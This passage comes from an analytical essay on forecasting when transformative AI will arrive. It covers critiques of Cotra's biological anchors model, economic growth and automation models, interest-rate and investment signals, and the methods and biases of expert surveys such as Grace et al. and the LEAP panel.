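The compute available overtakes the compute required in about 2047. Cotra made the same comparison for the entire weighted distribution of requirements. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution that a developer could afford by then. This gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if none of the anchors provides enough compute.

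The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model probably overstated the chances for the next few years, when a shortage of data or testing could hold up a project that had enough compute. She also thought it probably understated the chances for the distant future, because somebody might by then have found a method that needed less compute. In August 2022, she moved her own median to 2040.

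### The growth rate

The gap in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude, from 10²³ FLOP to roughly 10³⁵. Physical compute grows, and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Effective compute is the product of the two. If it multiplies by g every year, then

years to close the gap = 12 ÷ log₁₀ g

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Extra years if the requirement is 10³⁸ and not 10³¹ |
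|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 31 | 18 |
| 3.6-fold (what Cotra and Davidson expected, by Alexander's account) | 22 | 13 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's figure) | 12 | 7 |

Counting from 2020, these rates give 2051, 2042 and 2032. The last column shows that the choice of anchor also matters less when growth is faster. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which separates their dates by 18 years at the slowest rate and seven at the fastest.

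In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for the intervening years and the latest projections for the next few years. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030.

Alexander, who reports both results, attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI put the annual gain at about 200%, or threefold. Cotra and Davidson forecast prices and spending much more accurately, and roughly predicted the boom in data centres. They did not account for companies training their models for longer, which also added to physical compute.

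The share of the shortfall due to algorithms depends on the baseline. If Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude per year. Under Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, they account for a little over half, because she also expected physical compute to grow only about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI has it growing 3.6-fold. Correcting only her algorithmic rate would close the twelve-order-of-magnitude gap in 16 years, and correcting only her rate for physical compute would close it in 18.

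### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute it took to reach a given level of performance in different years. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

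That is roughly a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra assumed slower progress, with the compute required halving every two to three years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody could do the same for a transformative model before one existed. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten defends her on the grounds that no other study of the speed of algorithmic progress existed. Cotra does mention one, but most of it predates deep learning. The lack of other studies is a reason to start from Hernandez and Brown's rate, but not to slow it. At their rate the twelve-order gap would take 24 years to close, so Cotra's adjustment added about seven years.

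Matching AlexNet was also an easy target by 2019. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements, and hard ones. The rate also depends on whether we measure how quickly the best models improve or how quickly others can match them with less compute. For the second, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an expected 20-fold gain over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. If the rate at the frontier were that uncertain, the twelve-order gap could take from four to 14 years to close, even with physical compute growing exactly as Epoch AI estimates.

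Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they use more compute when they answer. A developer can match an older model with a smaller training run, but the extra compute used each time someone runs the new model offsets part of the saving. Some algorithms also save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from the growth in compute, and would slow down if that growth did. Multiplying the two rates as if they were independent ignores this possible link.

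The inventions that would add up to a threefold gain every year are also hard to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines some of them. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, reduced the compute required by a factor of two or three, and five other refinements together reduced it by a factor of less than 1.5. Another factor of two for tricks that earlier researchers left out brings the total to about ninefold. That covers only two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate, so the rest must come from other sources. Epoch AI calls software the least understood driver of AI progress.

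### Do the anchors matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 dialogue. He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no useful guide to the amount the other needs. He expected the first successful design to come from some other method, to which Cotra's parameters might not apply. Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky also distrusted Cotra's answer because it fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasters always put success thirty years away.

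Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) points out that Cotra did not assume deep learning would be the method that succeeded. She argued that once developers can afford a brute-force route, somebody may well succeed by that route or a cheaper one, so a new paradigm would bring the date forward. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* therefore treats the result as a soft upper limit. He also thought Moravec had done rather well compared with most people in 1988, who would have ignored the question.

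Yudkowsky's dialogue had anticipated the point about an upper limit. The point holds only if the brute-force route works, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen since February 2026, which makes that prediction look wrong.

The bigger problem with the bounding defence is that Cotra recommended treating 2050 as a central estimate, not a bound. She considered reading it as a bound but decided that the distortions in each direction roughly cancelled out. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, an upper limit of 2050 would still be correct, but a median of 2050 would be far off. Reading the model as a bound therefore makes it harder to refute but less useful. Karnofsky accepts that it gives people who have other reasons for short timelines no positive argument for changing their minds.

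There is now a little evidence about the anchors themselves. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. At that rate of growth, effective compute should reach the short-horizon median in about 2028.

Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to get feedback in training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Alexander thinks METR's results already rule out the short horizon, because models can now do tasks that take people hours. But if models that learned largely by predicting the next word can do 16-hour tasks, that is evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis.

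### One or two parameters

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model, for all its detail, did little more than work out the consequences of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper, even the amount required by the evolution anchor eventually becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander rejects the main objection, arguing that it is still useful to work out a date from an assumption about Moore's law, but concedes that the aside concerned the parameter that mattered most.

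Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the brain-sized model with a medium horizon (hours to days) barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. In the argument that followed his post, critics on Yudkowsky's side replied that two absurd estimates don't make the one in the middle credible, and that averaging helps only when the process behind the estimates is sound. They seem right that the cancelling is no evidence for the medium horizon, but it does show that the evolution anchor isn't the reason the date was so late.

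The same critics argued that reasoning models were the kind of shift Yudkowsky had warned about. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement therefore came from something Cotra had left out. Alexander considers reasoning a deviation from the trend that is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Crox's recalculation supports this, since it gave about 2030 without a new paradigm.

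They also objected to giving the model credit for its thoroughness, arguing that a report's length and equations are not evidence that it is right, and that Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier dates has held up better. Alexander agrees about the dates. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would invent something better well before 2050. So far the first seems to be happening, which supports his argument for an early date, although he expected deep learning to fall short.

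### Method or input?

Crox's result suggests that the inputs were the main problem, because the same rule with new growth rates gives a date close to current forecasts. People who used Cotra's framework in 2021 already disagreed widely. Karnofsky's median was about 40 years away, but he knew several people who had read the same report and estimated 15 years or less.

Agreement with current forecasts is weak confirmation. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether 10³⁵ FLOP is close to the true requirement. An error of three orders of magnitude would move the date by about three years at Epoch AI's rate, and by nearly eight at Cotra's. Compute also might not be the bottleneck. Karnofsky mentions the difficulty of giving an AI enough attempts at a task like scientific research, however much computing power the developer can buy. A review posted under Cotra's draft answers that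 anyone who believes this can enter a slower trend for data and use the same framework. This is true, but the user must then estimate that trend, which is the hard part of the forecast.

The method also made the bad input more damaging than necessary. Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, but treated the price trend and algorithmic progress as fixed rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this in 2022 and said the model was probably overconfident. Allowing algorithmic progress to vary between 1.3-fold and threefold a year would have produced a range of dates, from 2036 to 2051, for closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude. In Cotra's sensitivity analysis, timelines as short as today's median had less than a 10% chance.

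## Economic growth models: reading a date from output, automation and prices

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to bring about another industrial revolution. Growth economists look for such a revolution in data on output, wages and interest rates, so they need an economic definition of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy, following Cotra's draft, defined it as AI that makes gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) grow by roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate.

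Some forecasters extrapolate past world output until growth gets that fast. Others model how machines take over work, or check current statistics and market prices for signs of a take-off. The best-known date from these methods is 2047, but several of the models give no date.

### Extending the growth record

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took millennia. A simple equation describes an economy that grows faster as it gets bigger:

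dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is output, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink by a fixed ratio and have a finite sum, as on the superexponential curve for time horizons. Solving the equation gives

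Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

where Y₀ is output today. The right side falls to zero after 1/(b × g) years, where g is today's growth rate, and at that moment output is infinite.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this equation to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have meant the date as a joke. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then halved. Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of the equation to world output since 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects the centuries after it. He hoped this would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. He estimated b at 0.55 and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range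 of 16 years either way.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point and that the human economy is unstable, so output might soar or collapse. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of a surge. In one simulation, when he let growth use up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse. Epoch AI left Roodman's work out of a review of timeline models because it doesn't forecast AI itself, but the date of 2047 can serve as an AI forecast if we assume that AI would cause the surge. Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043. Replacing infinite output with this more realistic target moves the date only four years earlier.

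The date depends much more on recent growth. For output to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, with b at 0.55, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5%. Output actually took 19 years to double, which is only about 3.7% a year. Starting the same equation from that rate puts infinity in the late 2060s. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, includes a fit to data ending in 2000, with a median of 2031. Nineteen more years of ordinary growth moved the median 16 years later, to 2047. Growth has fallen increasingly behind the model's predictions since 1960, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that the last half-century lags far behind the long-run trend.

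The early data are weak as well. Researchers take most ancient population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who often inferred a population from their view of the local economy. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced one influential set of estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph. Roodman tested the effect of such errors by raising or lowering the whole series, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest figures, and his median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This is reassuring if the old figures are all too high or all too low, but less so if the atlas is wrong about how population growth changed over time, because that pattern suggests that growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution.

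Garfinkel concludes that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected that throwing out the bad data still leaves the period since 1500, when growth accelerated continuously. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals one, although any value above zero leads to infinity. But Roodman also found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are past.

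Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already modeled such episodes. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of output as three periods of exponential growth. In the model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. If the next change is comparable to the earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks.

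Hanson dated that change by assuming that the industrial period would last for as many doublings as an earlier one. Counting the doublings of total output gave 1976 and 1996, which had both passed. Counting only the doublings of the dominant mode gave 2067 and 2075. Hanson also repeated the exercise with data up to 1900, which gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but had industry becoming dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson therefore trusted the model's growth rates more than its timing. The growth rate now looks doubtful too, since the latest doubling of world output took 19 years, longer than the figure of about 15 years that Hanson gave as current in 2000.

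With so few past transitions, the forecaster's assumptions determine the date. Epoch AI describes a later model that builds on Hanson's but uses a probability distribution for the number of doublings before the next transition. This model gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2050 and a median arrival date after 2100.

Other economists doubt that growth is even exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. This corresponds to b = −1 in the equation above, and means that the growth rate slowly falls. Over longer periods the yearly amount does change, and according to Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, it increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. AI could cause another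 increase, but we can't predict when from three irregular ones.

### Automation and bottlenecks

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why growth accelerated for so long and then steadied. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, because an economy could use extra output to build more AI systems that do research, without needing a larger population. On this account, when AI can do researchers' work matters more than how far growth has fallen below its old trend, and past growth data can't show when that will happen.

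In models of automation, future growth depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) models a simple economy with two inputs, labour and rapidly improving information capital such as computers and software. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes a bottleneck and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. If it is above one, production relies increasingly on capital and growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital.

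Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divide the economy into tasks. Machines can replace workers in automated tasks, but one task is a poor substitute for another, so a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs someone to perform surgery. As automated tasks become cheap, spending shifts to the remaining ones, which then hold back growth. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, explains how two centuries of automation could coincide with fairly steady growth.

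If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines can do the automated tasks in unlimited amounts, the remaining tasks still limit output. The ceiling depends on whether displaced workers can move to those tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling on output if workers cannot move | Ceiling if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the old level | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
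| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Output can grow explosively for a while even if it has a ceiling. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is 26% a year, enough to meet Open Philanthropy's definition, while the same rise over a century is less than 5% a year. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends on how quickly automation spreads, which the forecaster has to assume.

In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, the ceiling disappears only when machines can do every task. If machines do all production work, the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves. If they also do all the research, output can reach infinity at a finite date, as in Roodman's equation. But the model doesn't predict when machines will reach either point. Like Nordhaus's simulation, it describes what follows once AI has arrived.

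Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, produces dates because it includes a model of AI development. People in the simulated economy decide how much to invest in chips and in research on better hardware and algorithms. The effective compute used in training determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the compute available for running AI determines how much of that work gets done. The extra output pays for more chips, although adjustment costs limit how fast anyone can build them. Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term also used for climate models that link the economy to emissions and warming.

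GATE's users must enter the effective compute that full automation would require. Cotra tried to derive essentially the same quantity from biology, so all the uncertainty about her anchors carries over to GATE's date. GATE calculates investment, whereas Cotra projected it with a fixed trend. It is therefore more useful for studying how the economy would respond to a given compute requirement than for estimating the requirement itself.

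### Signs in current statistics

Nordhaus also tested whether the acceleration had already started. His model implies that productivity growth should rise, capital should take a growing share of income, and information capital should become a larger part of the capital stock. He ran six tests of such implications on American data up to about 2015. The tests of capital's share and information capital's share were weakly positive, and the other four were negative or ambiguous.

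Nordhaus turned the positive results into dates by extrapolation. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The actual share was around 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% in about 2100, plus or minus 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century. These are straight-line extrapolations of a process that speeds up in Nordhaus's own model. They show how far the economy of 2015 was from a singularity, but they would have given a late date even if a singularity were only 20 years away.

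The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators. In July it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence of a transformation, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The growth rates of output and productivity were all neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and both continue trends that began long before current AI. The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so an old trend that continues will eventually count as strong evidence.

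The lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because it was unclear which result would indicate a singularity. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford researchers think this may happen at first, but that output would eventually grow faster than capital as each unit of capital became more productive.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from American productivity figures this year. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as companies began to profit from earlier investment in AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the recent figures with 2009, when measured productivity rose because labour inputs fell faster than output. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from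 its usual 3% a year to about 5%. The comparison with 2009 doesn't rule out an effect from AI, since automation also lets companies produce the same amount with fewer workers. But transformative AI, as Open Philanthropy defines it, requires much faster growth in output, and there is no sign of that yet.

### Interest rates and investment

Market prices might give an earlier signal because they depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that an approaching transformation should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill them have less reason to save too. The standard formula for the first effect is

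real interest rate = ρ + γ × expected growth in consumption

where ρ is impatience and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. In early 2023, the three economists concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years.

The signal from interest rates is weaker than the formula suggests when investors are unsure whether growth will jump. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and normal growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everybody knew that growth would jump to 30% in five years, the ten-year rate would be 17%. If they gave the jump a 20% chance, the rate would be only 4.6%. A bond is worth little to people who have just become rich, so its price mostly reflects the 80% chance of normal growth. In this calculation, a 20% chance of a jump can't add more than 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year rate, however large the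 jump.

Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily move rates by that much. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found real rates elevated but not clearly outside their historical range, and rated them as mild evidence. That rules out a widespread belief that explosive growth is a few years away, but is consistent with people giving it a modest probability or none.

The direction of the effect is also debatable. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, and so may anyone who wants to own capital before it becomes the main source of income. This extra saving would push interest rates down. Even a perfect reading of interest rates would reveal only what investors believe. If investors haven't thought much about AI, or have relied on the same forecasts as everyone else, interest rates add little evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

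Investment shows more directly what AI companies believe, and Sarma and colleagues count it among the inputs with real predictive value because investors stand to lose money. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They infer the size of the boom the companies expect from the investment data, but they assume the timing of a further boom, giving it a 50% chance in each year of a two-year window.

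### Why the dates come late or not at all

Roodman and Hanson get dates because they assume growth accelerates once an economy is large enough, whatever the cause. The automation models specify a cause, which makes them more informative, but they depend on an outside forecast of when AI will be able to do the work. Nordhaus's dates are late because he relies on aggregate statistics, which can change only after companies have put AI to use. Adoption can take a long time, as it did with electricity.

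The small initial size of the automated part of the economy causes a further delay. Suppose it makes up 0.1% of output and doubles every year. In the first year it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, far too little to stand out from normal fluctuations. It takes almost seven years to reach 10% of output, and only then can it add around 10 percentage points to annual growth. Somebody watching total output would see almost no effect for the first half of that period.

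Actual AI production seems to be growing faster than this. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year. National accounts largely miss this growth in output because they weight each industry by what people spend on it, and the price of a given amount of AI fell almost as fast as the amount grew. Nordhaus would add that cheap computation transforms an economy only if it can replace other things. Spending on AI has so far risen despite the falling price, as his model requires, but much of the money comes from investors betting on future demand.

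## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

In an expert survey, the organisers ask people who know the field when they expect a milestone, then report a summary of the answers. This requires no model of AI progress, and respondents can allow for things that a growth equation or a compute estimate leaves out, such as an unpublished result or a suspicion that a technique is nearly exhausted. But the organisers have to decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the replies, and some of these decisions change the estimated date by decades.

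In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median predicted date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

### From answers to a date

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six leading AI conferences and journals, found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for a reply. They got 2,778 responses (15%). Their invitations described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about the future of AI. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than humans. Most of the dates therefore came from people who had not studied the question closely.

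Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half of them gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. Across all the milestones, 206 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as time passed, which is impossible, and the researchers dropped those answers.

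Grace and colleagues then turned the three points into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, which starts at the present, has a long right tail and is set by two adjustable numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, which can be used to check whether the question's wording affected them. Among people who gave years, the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a median of 20 years fits these almost exactly, and it also gives a probability for each of the years the other half were asked about.

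| Years ahead | Chance of HLMI, from the curve for people who chose years | Median chance given by people who chose probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

The researchers had assigned people to the two wordings at random, so the groups should have agreed. In the full analysis, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for people who chose years and 34 years away for people who chose probabilities. The published figure of 2047, which is 24 years away, is a blend of the two. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same bias, and nobody has shown which wording gets closer to what people believe. (Wording can matter even more for small probabilities. In research for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put.)

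The overall result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the fitted gamma distributions with curves that match every answer exactly. A gamma distribution can't always pass through three points, and it sometimes misses badly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged all respondents' probabilities for each year, a procedure called a linear pool. This average changes little when the lowest answers become more extreme. If one person says 10% and another 1%, the average is 5.5%, and if the second person says 0.1%, it is still 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0% in these two cases. Adamczewski could not use that method here, because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a few people who were nearly certain would determine the result.

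### Two targets, 69 years apart

The median forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 75 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI, since occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

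The researchers chose at random who got which question, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap. The deployment explanation that Sarma and colleagues favour works only if many respondents ignored the instruction in both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which may account for a little of the gap. But by 2051 the average chance of FAOL was still only 20%, while the chance of HLMI had passed 50%. For this assumption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to believe that a war or some other disaster would prevent more than half of the cases in which AI would otherwise have reached FAOL.

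The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. Researchers could test this by asking for the HLMI date after the same questions about occupations.

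Respondents gave much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, so the gap isn't just a product of the statistics. Among those who answered in years, the median was 70 years for FAOL and 20 for HLMI. But the averaging makes the FAOL date unstable. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The average of two such clusters can stay around 50% for a long time, although few people give answers near 50%. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the average chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843.

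The average chance of HLMI climbs from 20% to 50% in 16 years, while the chance of FAOL takes 59 years to make the same climb. Because the FAOL curve is so flat, a slight change of opinion moves its median a long way. This may be why the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and the HLMI date only 13.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and takes the median respondent instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is the better choice, but is very confident that a summary should show how far people disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. Journalists and other writers have mostly repeated only the earlier HLMI date.

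### Who answers, and when

The choice of sample also affects the date. For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee questioned people in 2018 at two mainstream AI conferences and at a third devoted to human-level AI. Those at the third gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, for every milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reported a median of 2030 for HLMI among people who had taken its open online survey in 2025. That survey defined HLMI as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which is an easier standard to meet than being better at every task. But people who seek out a forecasting survey by the creators of *AI 2027* are also likely to take short timelines seriously.

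Choosing respondents by employer can skew a sample just as much. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff the same questions in *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's employees may know about unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also chose to work at a company whose leaders expect powerful AI soon, and a survey can't separate what they have learned there from what they believed when they joined.

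Professional background seems to matter less. In the first three waves of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not far above the 20 or so expected by chance. These results do not support the idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than people in the industry, although only about a quarter of the panel's industry members worked at the five best-known AI companies.

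Surveys of researchers also go out of date. The HLMI median moved from 2061 to 2060 in the six years after 2016, then jumped to 2047 in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Some of that jump could have come from adding four conferences and journals to the two surveyed in 2022, but respondents from the original two answered very similarly to the others. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. AI Impacts has since announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the summary "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the typical researcher in 2024 probably gave a date before 2047.

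### The LEAP panel

LEAP avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and about 1,400 members of the public. When a result changes, the organisers can check whether individuals have changed their minds.

The experts' median of 2050 for AGI comes from the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The quartiles that the Forecasting Research Institute reported, 2039 and 2065, allow a rough estimate of the median without that assumption. If F is the probability of AGI by a given year on the assumption, the unconditional median is the year in which

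0.8 × F = 0.5

or F = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% date of 2050 and the 75% date of 2065, which puts the median at about 2057. The 25% date moves only from 2039 to about 2042, because the 20% of cases without AGI this century matter less early on. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. If their uncertainty is similar to the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

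Another question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, whereas the experts' answers about AGI imply a chance of about 20% by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is an average and the second is a median. But LEAP's definition of AGI also requires AI to beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation, and a majority of the panel to agree that it has. AI could transform society without meeting either condition. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' date for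 transformative AI is using their answer to the stricter question about AGI.

The panel had also answered the Richter Scale question nine months earlier. Among those who took part both times, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These net changes are small, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

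The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that its members aren't just extrapolating the past trend. At the start of the wave, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate. Yet the median expert's date for 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so a 2030 date implies that progress will slow to one doubling every two or three years. Experts may expect a slowdown, they may have taken "eight hours or more" to include much longer tasks, or they may have answered the two questions without checking one against the other. Superforecasters chose 2028, although Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had underestimated recent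 progress more than AI experts had.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

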